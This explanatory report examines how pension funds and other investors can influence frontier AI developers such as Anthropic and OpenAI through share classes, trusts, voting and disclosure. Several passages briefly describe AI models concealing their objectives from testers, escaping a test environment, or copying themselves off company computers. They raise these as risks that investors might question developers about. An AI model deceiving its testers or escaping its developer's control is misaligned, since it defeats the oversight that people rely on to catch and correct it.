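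Sovereign wealth funds answer to a state. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and Qatar's sovereign fund bought Anthropic shares in the same sale as the Ontario teachers' pension fund. A government has broader reasons than a pension fund to fear a catastrophe, since it is responsible for its citizens' lives as well as their savings. But it may also want influence in a strategic industry. Citizens who object to the fund's investments can't sue, as a pension fund's members might.

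Founders and employees invest on their own behalf. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary voting shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each stake is worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which may affect their motives but doesn't give pensioners a claim on them. Dario and Daniela Amodei also owe duties as directors, but to Anthropic rather than to savers.

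Corporate backers supply some of the largest sums. Seven technology companies bought Anthropic shares privately in November, supplying 22% of the money raised in that month's sales. Anthropic names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, all of which sell chips or computing power. Nolan (2026) valued Google's existing stake at about $135 billion in June, or 14% of Anthropic's value at the time. In April Google had promised up to $40 billion more, $30 billion of it only if Anthropic met certain milestones. These companies' directors owe their duties to their own companies, so an Nvidia director, for example, has reason to care how many chips Anthropic buys. As *McRitchie* confirmed, directors need not protect their shareholders' other investments.

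By a rough estimate, holders who fall outside trustee-style duties own roughly a quarter of Anthropic, before counting Amazon, other employees or any government. A price of $83 a share and a value of $1.5 trillion imply about 18 billion shares. The founders own about 9% of them, and the Public Benefit Fund, a charitable-sounding vehicle that Anthropic set up itself, owns about 5%. Google holds the rest of that quarter, though the new shares will have diluted its stake a little. Everyone who bought in the public offering together owns about 6% of the company.

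Pension funds own much of Alphabet and Nvidia, so some of the money those companies invest in AI is indirectly theirs. But when Google invests in Anthropic, Alphabet's board decides on Alphabet's behalf, and a rule that bound every pension trustee would not bind that board.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote. The table combines the descriptions in Lichtenberg and Anthropic's prospectus.

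| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
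| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ...". If the teachers' fund bought $50 million of shares at the offer price, it would get about 602,000 votes. That would be about 0.01% of the total, even if the only Class A shares were the founders' and those sold in the offering. Waiting wouldn't help the fund, because issuing more shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1%.

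Outside shareholders could become important if the founders disagreed. When a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes, so Class A holders in effect decide. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. That may take a long time, because the founders can name confidential, ranked successors, according to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026). Even afterwards, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, a device that companies once used to slow hostile takeovers.

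Existing investors had a chance to object before the listing, when Anthropic asked them to approve the founders' special share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. They evidently approved it, since the share now exists. Fiduciaries among them could defend that choice on financial grounds. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class of shares trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may partly arise because founders of the most promising companies can demand more control, but the figures still make it hard to argue that buying shares with weak votes is imprudent.

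### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

As of late October, four of the trust's five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They have no beneficiaries of the kind the teachers' trustees have. The trust is what lawyers call a *purpose trust*, and its purpose is the same as Anthropic's stated public benefit.

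A purpose trust can aim directly at preventing extinction, without having to express the harm as lost returns, but it is difficult to enforce. According to *Amoral Drift*, Anthropic's lawyers said that the company could sue over the trust, as could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. These parties might sue trustees who sacrificed profits, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let the company take profitable risks.

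Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. It can do so only indirectly, because the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). To block the release of a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them. They would also need to know about the release in time. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

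As of 7 October, the trust had also left one of its four board seats empty for months after a director resigned. That left its appointees with only three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. All three appointees have important roles on the board. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is lead independent director, while Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the safety and risk committee. But the trust's right to appoint a majority of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its nominating committee does not have to be independent. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee.

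It's less clear who can overrule the trust. The company's charter before the listing had no provision for other shareholders to do so, and loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, even though they are the people it is supposed to restrain. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and considers it better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

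Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on decisions such as releasing a powerful but dangerous model. So Anthropic's executives normally make these decisions unless directors intervene.

### OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26% of OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The foundation can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trust appears to have no equally direct power.

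The foundation is therefore a controlling investor that does owe a fiduciary duty. A charity's directors owe their duties to its purposes, and OpenAI's purpose concerns all of humanity. Their duty therefore covers catastrophic risk more naturally than a pension trustee's does, and an attorney general can enforce it. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which creates a conflict of interest. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has reduced this conflict in the safety committee, whose chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. In routine cases, an internal group advises on a model's risks, and the decision to release it is made by the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place.

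Founders control Meta and Alphabet through shares with ten votes each, and neither company has a body like Anthropic's trust to choose directors. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's. The teachers' trustee can question Alphabet's board about dangerous AI abilities, but if Page and Brin voted together, all the other shareholders combined could not make the board change its testing.

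Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have no controlling shareholder, so ordinary investors could in principle replace their directors. AI developers depend on these companies for computing power. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers (quoted in *Amoral Drift*), although OpenAI has since found other suppliers. Pension funds may therefore have more voting power over a developer's suppliers than over the developer. To use that power for AI safety, they would have to persuade a supplier's board, such as Microsoft's, that restraining a large customer was good for the supplier.

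### Employees and suppliers who want growth

*Amoral Drift* casts doubt on whether structures like these will keep AI companies safe. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the phrase "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a company because he plans to raise its profits by polluting. Each shareholder knows that her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible and sells. Directors who fear losing their jobs in such a takeover start polluting before anyone bids. The usual defence is to give shareholders less power, for instance through unequal voting rights or a board that chooses its own successors.

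The Harvard chapter argues that AI companies have protected themselves against shareholders, when the greater threat comes from employees and suppliers. These groups often own large stakes, so they want growth, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or their servers. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the non-profit board fired Altman. The board had no shareholders to fear, but employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, and Altman returned within days. The employees had also stood to lose a sale of their shares, which later closed at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before.

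The chapter says it can only speculate about why the employees acted as they did. They might have rebelled out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board explained itself badly. Both companies have since changed their structures. Anthropic's listing will let employees sell shares on an open market, so they will depend less on any one private sale, but they will also see every day how a delayed product affects their wealth. The Class E shares give them formal votes in addition to the informal power the chapter describes. Employees can use that power to push for or against caution. Dina notes that Ben Mann, an early Anthropic employee who co-leads its experimental team, was among the insiders who signed a July 2026 letter to the US government about pacing frontier AI.

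One remedy in the chapter is to tie employees' share awards to safety goals, though it concedes that safety is hard to measure and that an award paid out after three years would not make employees worry about a danger decades away. Another is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. An American pension trustee who bought one would have to justify lending the fund's money on terms that lose money whenever the company meets those goals. She could argue that the fund's other investments gained more from the added safety than the fund lost on the bond, but for most funds the loss would be much easier to prove than the gain.

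### Directors who might sacrifice investors

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about directors having too much power. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises their paper, *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, several American state pension funds sold Unilever investments, and Fried and Reiter argue that the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever then transferred rights that let the sales continue, so the board had hurt investors without achieving its aim.

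Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board came close to the same result in 2023. Firing Altman threatened the company's financing and partnerships, and afterwards most of the board left, as did several prominent safety researchers. Fried and Reiter argue that Anthropic was less dangerous to investors because a large enough majority of them could remove the mission's guardians. They call this power a "kill switch" and accept that it also makes the guardians less effective at protecting safety.

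The 2023 episode is weak evidence for either criticism. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal, according to Stokel-Walker. The episode shows that a board can lose a dispute with its staff, but not what would happen if directors stopped a dangerous model and could explain why. The Ben & Jerry's case is also a poor guide to how much sacrifice investors should accept, because the harm the company wanted to avoid would not have damaged the other investments of Unilever's shareholders. Even a mild AI disaster could cost the teachers' fund several times what it would lose if an overcautious board made the fund's Anthropic shares worthless.

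Fried and Reiter are still right that a pension fund buying Anthropic shares lets people it did not choose decide how much of its money to give up for safety, and it can't remove them if they decide badly. Trustees can accept that risk by buying a small stake or demanding a low price. Axios wrote that some investors might value the stock less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

### Would more votes make AI safer?

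If Anthropic abolished its special share classes and gave every ordinary share one vote, Google would become one of the largest voters. It would have more votes than the seven founders combined if its stake were still close to 14%. Google competes with Anthropic and also sells it computing power. Amazon would gain votes too, while the teachers' fund would still have almost none. Equal votes would therefore initially move power from founders who say they fear a catastrophe to companies that profit from greater use of computing power. Pension funds would gain power only slowly, as they bought more shares.

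Over time, index fund managers might become the largest voters. Their clients are diversified savers with much to gain from preventing a disaster, but the managers spend little on stewardship and face legal threats when they press companies. Hedge funds would vote too, and one that held Anthropic shares for only a year, and owned little else, would want faster product launches. Stronger voting rights would probably help safety only if diversified owners used them and had better information about AI than they have now.

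The effect of founder control depends on who the founders are, because it shields cautious and reckless chief executives equally from shareholder pressure. Zuckerberg and the Anthropic founders have similar voting power, and no investor can adjust it according to how carefully the founders behave.

Rights to information and to sue carry less of this danger, because they let investors check on a company without taking control of it. Publishing the trust's agreements, as loops urges, would help the teachers' trustees judge whether anyone could stop an unsafe release. Delaware law also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Together, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the company or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. With $50 million of Anthropic, the teachers' fund would easily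 qualify. It would probably lose, because Delaware courts accept a balance struck by informed, disinterested directors unless no sensible person would have approved it. The fund would have a better chance if the board had released a model without reading its safety tests, because the directors would then struggle to show they were informed.

### Limits on pressing a company

American securities rules also restrict how investors can use their votes. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must publish a detailed statement of their plans, called Schedule 13D, unless they are not trying to influence control of the company, in which case they can file the much shorter Schedule 13G. In February 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on who can use the shorter form. Investors can still use it if they explain to management their views and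 how these might affect their votes, but an investor who "exerts pressure on management" to adopt a specific policy, for example by threatening to vote against directors until they agree, may lose it. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the guidance.

BlackRock could therefore tell an AI company that it prefers outside testing of new models. If it made its support for directors depend on such testing, it might have to file the long form, which large index managers avoid because they hold more than 5% of so many companies. The rule restricts smaller investors less, but their votes also matter less. The teachers' fund, for example, holds far less than 5% of any company and can press as hard as it likes. But if it agreed with other funds to vote together, the SEC could count all their shares as one holding.

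A shareholder can also put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Under thresholds the SEC set in 2020, she must have held voting shares worth at least $25,000 for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. People who bought in Anthropic's offering will not have held their shares for a year until late November 2027, so their first opportunity will probably be the 2028 meeting. Most such proposals are only requests, which the board may ignore even if they pass.

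A company can exclude a shareholder proposal about its ordinary business unless the proposal raises an important policy issue. In February 2025 the SEC's staff said it would ask whether the issue was significant to that particular company, not just to society. This test may help a proposal about catastrophic risk at Anthropic, whose prospectus warns of the danger, and hurt the same proposal at a bank that only uses Claude. In November 2025 the staff announced that it would not rule on most disputes over exclusion during the proxy season that ended in September 2026. A company that excluded a proposal that season faced little risk of SEC action, and the shareholder's main remedy was to sue. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had also suggested that Delaware law might not entitle shareholders to make advisory proposals.

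### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Smaller-scale research continued.

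Shareholders did not vote for the delay, and public shareholders could not have forced it. Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down since September, before Anthropic's shares were listed. A mutual fund manager might have privately urged him to be careful, but the simplest explanation is that Anthropic's leaders wanted the delay and no investor could stop them. This is some evidence for insulating managers from shareholders, since an executive who could lose his job over a weak quarter would have found it harder to announce a delay so soon after a listing.

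Anthropic had as much freedom from investors because of its cash as it did because of its share classes. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus and still had $131 billion. The November sales brought in another $117.6 billion before costs. Investors cannot discipline a company by refusing to fund it when it has enough cash to wait many times longer than six weeks. That may change, because Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing power than it has in cash, and Mowshowitz expects those commitments to grow. If Anthropic has to borrow, lenders could write safety conditions into the contract, which its ordinary shareholders cannot do. A falling share price could also influence the company through its employees, whose pay depends partly on the stock.

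The delay is stronger evidence about who controls the pace of training than about safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In October, Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone and would leave most pacing measures to the industry. The six-week delay is a modest exception to that policy. The teachers' trustees had no more power to demand it than they will have to stop Amodei if competitors gain ground and he decides to start training early.

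## What institutional investors ask of AI firms

Asking an AI company a question costs a fund very little and requires no votes. The teachers' trustees can't stop Anthropic from starting a training run early, but they can ask who decides when it starts. The question would be harder for the board to ignore if investors holding a large part of the shares asked it together. Big investors have begun to question companies about AI in this way, but mostly about how companies use it and rarely about whether developers can control it.

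*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. Researchers asked what real-world aims and specific actions investors could pursue, and what would help them to do so. Most of the participants worked in stewardship teams that deal with listed companies. Their job is to talk to boards and they were willing to spend time on AI, so they are probably more interested in the subject than the average investor. They could use their main tools, votes and meetings with management, at Alphabet or Microsoft, but not at most of the companies that only build frontier models. Anthropic, for example, was still private when the study came out in April.

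Sodali & Co's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* found that 26 of 65 major investment managers had set out what they expect of companies on AI. Another 15 said they had discussed it with companies, and the other 24 had done neither. The managers with stated expectations broadly agree that companies should have directors who understand AI, adopt a formal policy on its ethical use, include AI in their risk management, and explain all this in their annual reports.

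American investors seem to have put less in writing. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), from the shareholder group Majority Action, reports that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentions AI in its voting guidelines. A manager can still raise AI in meetings, but the teachers' trustees would struggle to tell from such guidelines how the manager will vote on their behalf.

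### The $11 trillion statement

In October 2026 a coalition of investors published joint expectations of companies. The investors manage more than $11 trillion in total, only part of which is in AI companies. Caldecott lists four expectations: published principles and policies, board oversight, evidence that the company puts its policies into practice, and assessments of AI's impact.

The signatories are probably members of the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which the non-profit World Benchmarking Alliance organises. The Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025) counted 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in the coalition in November 2025. The last two expectations also resemble requests in the Alliance's *2024 Investor Statement Ethical AI* (2024), which particularly emphasised human rights impact assessments (studies of how a product might harm people's rights).

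The coalition has had some success in getting companies to publish AI principles. Of the 44 companies it approached, 19 published new ones between 2022 and 2024. It first wrote to them in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so some of the 19 would probably have written principles anyway. Nobody can say how many, because there is no similar group of companies that the coalition didn't contact. Since 2024 it has also asked for proof that companies follow their principles and a clear account of who is responsible, among other things. The PRI (2025), which gave the coalition an award for this work, reported that 37 companies had replied and 26 conversations were under way.

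A frontier developer could meet most of the October expectations without becoming any safer. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its models, has a safety and risk committee on its board, and releases test results with its new models. It has also told investors that advanced AI may threaten humanity. An investor who checked Anthropic against the four expectations might rate it highly without learning anything about whether it can control its next model.

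The expectations are reasonable for ordinary companies. A bank that uses AI to approve loans should have a policy, a responsible director and some evidence that the system treats applicants fairly. But the coalition approaches companies in many industries, and a request that makes sense for all of them will rarely address the dangers specific to a frontier laboratory.

### Responsible AI and loss of control

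Most of these questions fall under "responsible AI", which Calvello contrasts with the safety of frontier models. Altiorem's *AI in your portfolio*, a summary of a guide for endowments, adds environmental damage and malicious use to the concerns about bias, privacy and lost jobs. Of these, only malicious use clearly overlaps with catastrophic AI risk, and it also includes ordinary fraud.

Thomas Abrams of the PRI describes connecting AI to the network's existing priorities of human rights, governance, climate and nature. The PRI encourages its members to handle AI through "familiar stewardship and risk-management approaches" and points them to work by others. This makes it easier for a fund to start, because staff who already ask about child labour can add questions about facial recognition. But their experience doesn't help them judge whether a model is hiding its objectives from its testers.

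Scottish Widows, a British pension provider, recommends in *The AI challenge* that investors ask companies about bias assessments, about how they explain their systems' decisions, and about human oversight in high-impact uses. It adds that investors can vote against companies that manage these risks badly. Human oversight usually means something narrower than preventing loss of control, such as having a doctor check an AI system's diagnosis before treating the patient. A developer can require such checks of every hospital that buys its model and still be unable to contain the model during the developer's own tests.

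Railpen, which manages the pensions of Britain's railway workers, starts much closer to the case for acting on catastrophic risk. It calls itself a universal owner and accepts a duty to understand risks that could affect the stability of the economy "for decades into the future". But it describes the long-term risks of AI as "virtually unknown", and its framework covers only the short and medium term. That limit is understandable, because a company can't usefully answer questions about dangers nobody can describe. Some long-term dangers have early signs, however. Railpen could ask an AI developer how a model got out of a test environment last July without forecasting what models will do in 2050.

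The Canadian shareholder group SHARE uses categories that could cover more of the harm from an AI catastrophe. Its *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of materiality: *financial materiality* concerns risks to individual assets, *systemic materiality* concerns risks across industries or regions, and *impact materiality* concerns the effect of investments on society and the environment. If an AI disaster damaged the rest of a fund's portfolio, that would count as systemic, while deaths among people with no connection to the fund would count as impact. SHARE says investors *may* consider impact, which leaves a fund free not to.

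Investors ask much more about bias than about loss of control, partly because bias has already harmed people and is the subject of laws and court cases, so a fund can show how it might cost a company money. A diversified fund also owns thousands of companies that use AI but only a few that build frontier models. Companies' answers about bias are also easier to check. A bank can test whether its model rejects older applicants by running past applications through it. To find out whether a frontier model could copy itself out of a company's computers, a fund would need outside specialists with deep access to the model, and it would have to trust their judgment.

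Investors could ask frontier developers better questions, such as Calvello's about who can verify a company's controls and who can halt deployment. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish a map of their governance and a register of their decisions, and names large asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds among those who could press for them. The paper argues that publishing these documents would not help a laboratory's competitors, because they would reveal how it makes decisions but not how its models work. A public register would also spare the teachers' trustees the legal trouble of receiving private information about a listed company.

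### Votes on AI proposals

Some shareholders have put their requests to a vote. In 2024 a proposal at Apple for more transparency about AI won 37.5% of the votes, according to Sustainable Investor. A similar proposal at Netflix won about 43% that June, and one at Microsoft for a report on the data the company uses to train AI won about 36% in December. Sodali & Co finds that AI proposals have attracted nearly twice the support of comparable ESG proposals, although no AI proposal has passed.

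AI proposals won less support in 2026. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) counted eight at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart, and the one at IBM received 2.4% of the vote. At Meta's May meeting, a request for a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI got 10.2%, and one about data protection and AI chatbots got 6.6%. The most popular shareholder proposal there, for an annual vote on executives' pay, got 27.1%. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* gives nearly the same figures from the preliminary count.

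Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes make these percentages hard to read. *Meta AGM Results* puts his holding at 3,418,879,127 votes. If that is still about 61% of the total, everyone else has about 2.19 billion. Suppose that he voted against every shareholder proposal, and that owners of between 75% and 100% of the other votes took part. If a proposal got a fraction *p* of all the votes cast, its support among the other shareholders was

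*p* × (*Z* + *N*) / *N*

where *Z* is the number of Zuckerberg's votes and *N* is the number that other shareholders cast. For the report on AI data, this comes to between 26% and 31%.

| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 26–31% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 17–20% |
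| Climate commitments | 6.9% | 18–21% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 68–82% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 69–84% |

Zuckerberg's control probably decided the votes on equal voting rights and pay, where most other shareholders seem to have voted against him. But both AI proposals would have failed by a wide margin even if he had not voted. The PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* records 9.93% support for an earlier version of the data report proposal, so support has hardly changed.

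Investors' preference for governance proposals over social ones extends well beyond Meta. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that governance proposals at technology companies averaged 37% support in 2026, compared with 13% for both environmental and social ones. Support was also strongly correlated with the recommendations of ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote. When ISS opposed a proposal, average support ranged from 3% to 17%, depending on the type of proposal. Cooley warns that this is only a correlation, and ISS may oppose proposals that investors already dislike. Even so, an AI safety campaigner with limited time might do better to try to persuade ISS than to write to many pension funds individually.

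The proposals behind Apple's 37.5% and IBM's 2.4% asked for different things, at companies with different owners, so the fall between them is not evidence of a collapse of interest in AI. There were also fewer proposals of every kind after the SEC's staff stopped ruling on most attempts to exclude them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that shareholders submitted about 789 in 2026, down from 951 the year before. Amazon tried to exclude seven, none of which went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. In 2025 the staff had agreed with Amazon on only five of its twelve requests.

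More importantly, these votes were hardly ever about catastrophe. The climate proposal at Meta, like similar ones at Amazon and Alphabet, concerned how the company would keep its climate promises given how much electricity AI needs. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that all three boards opposed the proposals because the companies already publish climate information. None of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta concerned loss of control. The results are therefore weak evidence of how investors would vote on a proposal such as one for outside tests of whether a model can escape its developer's supervision. A vote on a proposal like that at Anthropic in 2028 would be much better evidence, even if the proposal had no chance of passing.

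### Fifteen questions on which investors disagree

As Caldecott points out, the October statement takes no position on whether companies should release their most capable models openly, or on who should pay when AI replaces workers. A coalition of dozens of investors would find it hard to agree on either. At a large PRI conference in Amsterdam that month, Caldecott heard many calls for companies to have AI policies but very little about what the policies should contain.

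Caldecott helps run Silicon Boundaries, a project of Oxford University and Theia Finance Labs that studies how AI could affect society and investors' portfolios. Its central idea is a safe operating space between adopting too much AI faster than society can absorb it, which causes social harm, and adopting too little, which wastes its benefits and the money already spent on data centres. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* (2026) set out nine kinds of boundary in March, including financial stability, democratic integrity, and safety and security. By October the framework had 45 boundaries, and the project's draft assessment found that Anthropic directly touched at least 20.

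Unlike most of the others, this framework includes frontier hazards, but listing them doesn't tell an investor what to do about them. On 29 October the project published *What do you believe about AI?*, a research note with fifteen questions that reasonable investors might answer differently. Five are about frontier AI, including whether to slow progress and whether developers should submit to independent audits. Three are about power, and seven are about uses of AI such as military work. Each question has two possible answers, so there are 32,768 possible sets of beliefs.

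People's answers to these questions are often related. Someone who fears a catastrophe from frontier AI often answers the other questions with that in mind. The project therefore describes seven typical investors, or *archetypes*, according to the risk each puts first. The table lists them, with invented examples of how each might react to Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model.

| Archetype | Main worry | Possible reaction to the delay |
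|---|---|---|
| Safety first | Catastrophe and loss of control | Extend it until outsiders have checked the safeguards |
| Security first | A rival power taking a decisive lead | Accept it only if it doesn't help that rival |
| Fairness first | Present harm to workers, children and communities | Ask what the company will do about those harms meanwhile |
| Growth first | Losing the benefits of AI | End it as soon as possible |
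| Power spread | Control by a few firms or states | Oppose any joint delay that protects the leading firms |
| Self-reliance | Dependence on foreign models and chips | Use the time to build up a domestic alternative |
| Capital discipline | Spending far ahead of returns | Welcome it if it also postpones spending |

The safety-first and capital-discipline investors might both vote for the delay, but for unrelated reasons. They would disagree if the company proposed spending an extra $10 billion on safety research.

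The seven archetypes are simplifications, and Caldecott expects few investors to fit one exactly. They come from positions the project saw in public debate, and no survey shows how many investors belong to each, so capital discipline could be far more or far less common among pension funds than safety first. But the note shows that investors can take AI very seriously and want opposite things from the same company.

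Trustees can disagree even if they accept the same figures. Suppose two of the teachers' trustees both put the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 1%, and both expect it to destroy 40% of the fund's $10 billion. The first thinks a slowdown at the leading American developers would lower the chance to 0.8%, saving the fund an expected $8 million a year. The second thinks a slowdown would put a less careful foreign developer in front and raise the chance to 1.2%, costing the fund an expected $8 million a year. Both have weighed the risk properly, but they will vote in opposite ways. A judge reviewing their reasoning would have no ground for calling either imprudent unless one had ignored good evidence about foreign developers.

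Some of this disagreement is factual, such as how rivals would respond to a slowdown, and better evidence might settle it. Other disagreements are about values. Older and younger members, for example, can agree on every probability and still want different things. Asking members would help trustees learn how common each view is, but the trustees would still have to decide how to act on a 60–40 split.

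Trustees with opposing views may still support the same modest requests. A trustee who wants faster AI has reason to ask whether the company protects its models from theft, since a stolen model helps competitors. But even independent audit is one of the fifteen disputed questions, because some investors will think audits too slow or too likely to leak secrets. A broad coalition will therefore tend to make requests that no member opposes, usually for a policy or a report.

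### Measuring what companies do

Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* that trustworthy AI can be good business, because people use systems they trust and the resulting sales attract investment. But they say investors have no common set of indicators for telling companies that manage AI risks well from those that only promise to.

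Their business argument works best for faults that customers notice. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, users will complain and may switch to another. But a model that conceals its objectives could satisfy customers until it does something terrible, and meanwhile its developer would look more trustworthy than a competitor that admitted to problems.

ESG ratings show how badly measurement can go even with more familiar subjects. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings of the same companies. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.92 for credit ratings from Moody's and S&P. More than half of the disagreement came from measuring the same thing in different ways. One agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by how many leave each year, and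 another by how many sue. Most of the rest came from covering different topics, and very little from weighting topics differently.

The share of companies counted as having board oversight of AI depends on how oversight is defined. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative collects information on how companies govern AI and shares it with investors. Its latest report, *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), covers almost 3,000 companies in 11 industries. According to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, 40% of them report that the board or a committee has some role in overseeing AI. According to Scottish Widows, just 1.6% of companies explicitly disclose full responsibility at that level.

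The two figures may come from different samples, and they don't contradict each other. A board that hears one presentation on AI each year has some role in overseeing AI but hasn't taken full responsibility for it. A fund that votes against directors of companies without board oversight would therefore have to define oversight before it knew whether it was objecting to 60% of companies or 98%.

Both figures also measure what companies disclose, which is much easier to collect than evidence of what they do. Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot* reports that 38% of major technology companies publish ethical principles for AI, but that none publishes the results of a human rights impact assessment. Principles are easy to write, but publishing an assessment might reveal failings that critics and their lawyers could use against the company.

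Some AI researchers worry about *safetywashing*, the counterpart of greenwashing, in which a company presents something else as progress on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues tested for it in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave many language models a general capability score and checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed it. On several popular benchmarks the two rose together, so a developer could report a better safety result just by building a more powerful model. An investor who rewarded such results might be funding the capability that worries her. Other benchmarks, including some that test for dangerous knowledge or for flattering the user, didn't follow this pattern.

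Specialists can also grade developers directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading companies in several areas. In its July 2025 index, no company got more than a D for its planning against existential danger, although Anthropic got a C+ overall. This is more relevant to the teachers' trustees than a conventional ESG score because it covers the danger they are worried about. But the panel relied mostly on documents and companies' own answers, and trustees should take into account the institute's strong views.

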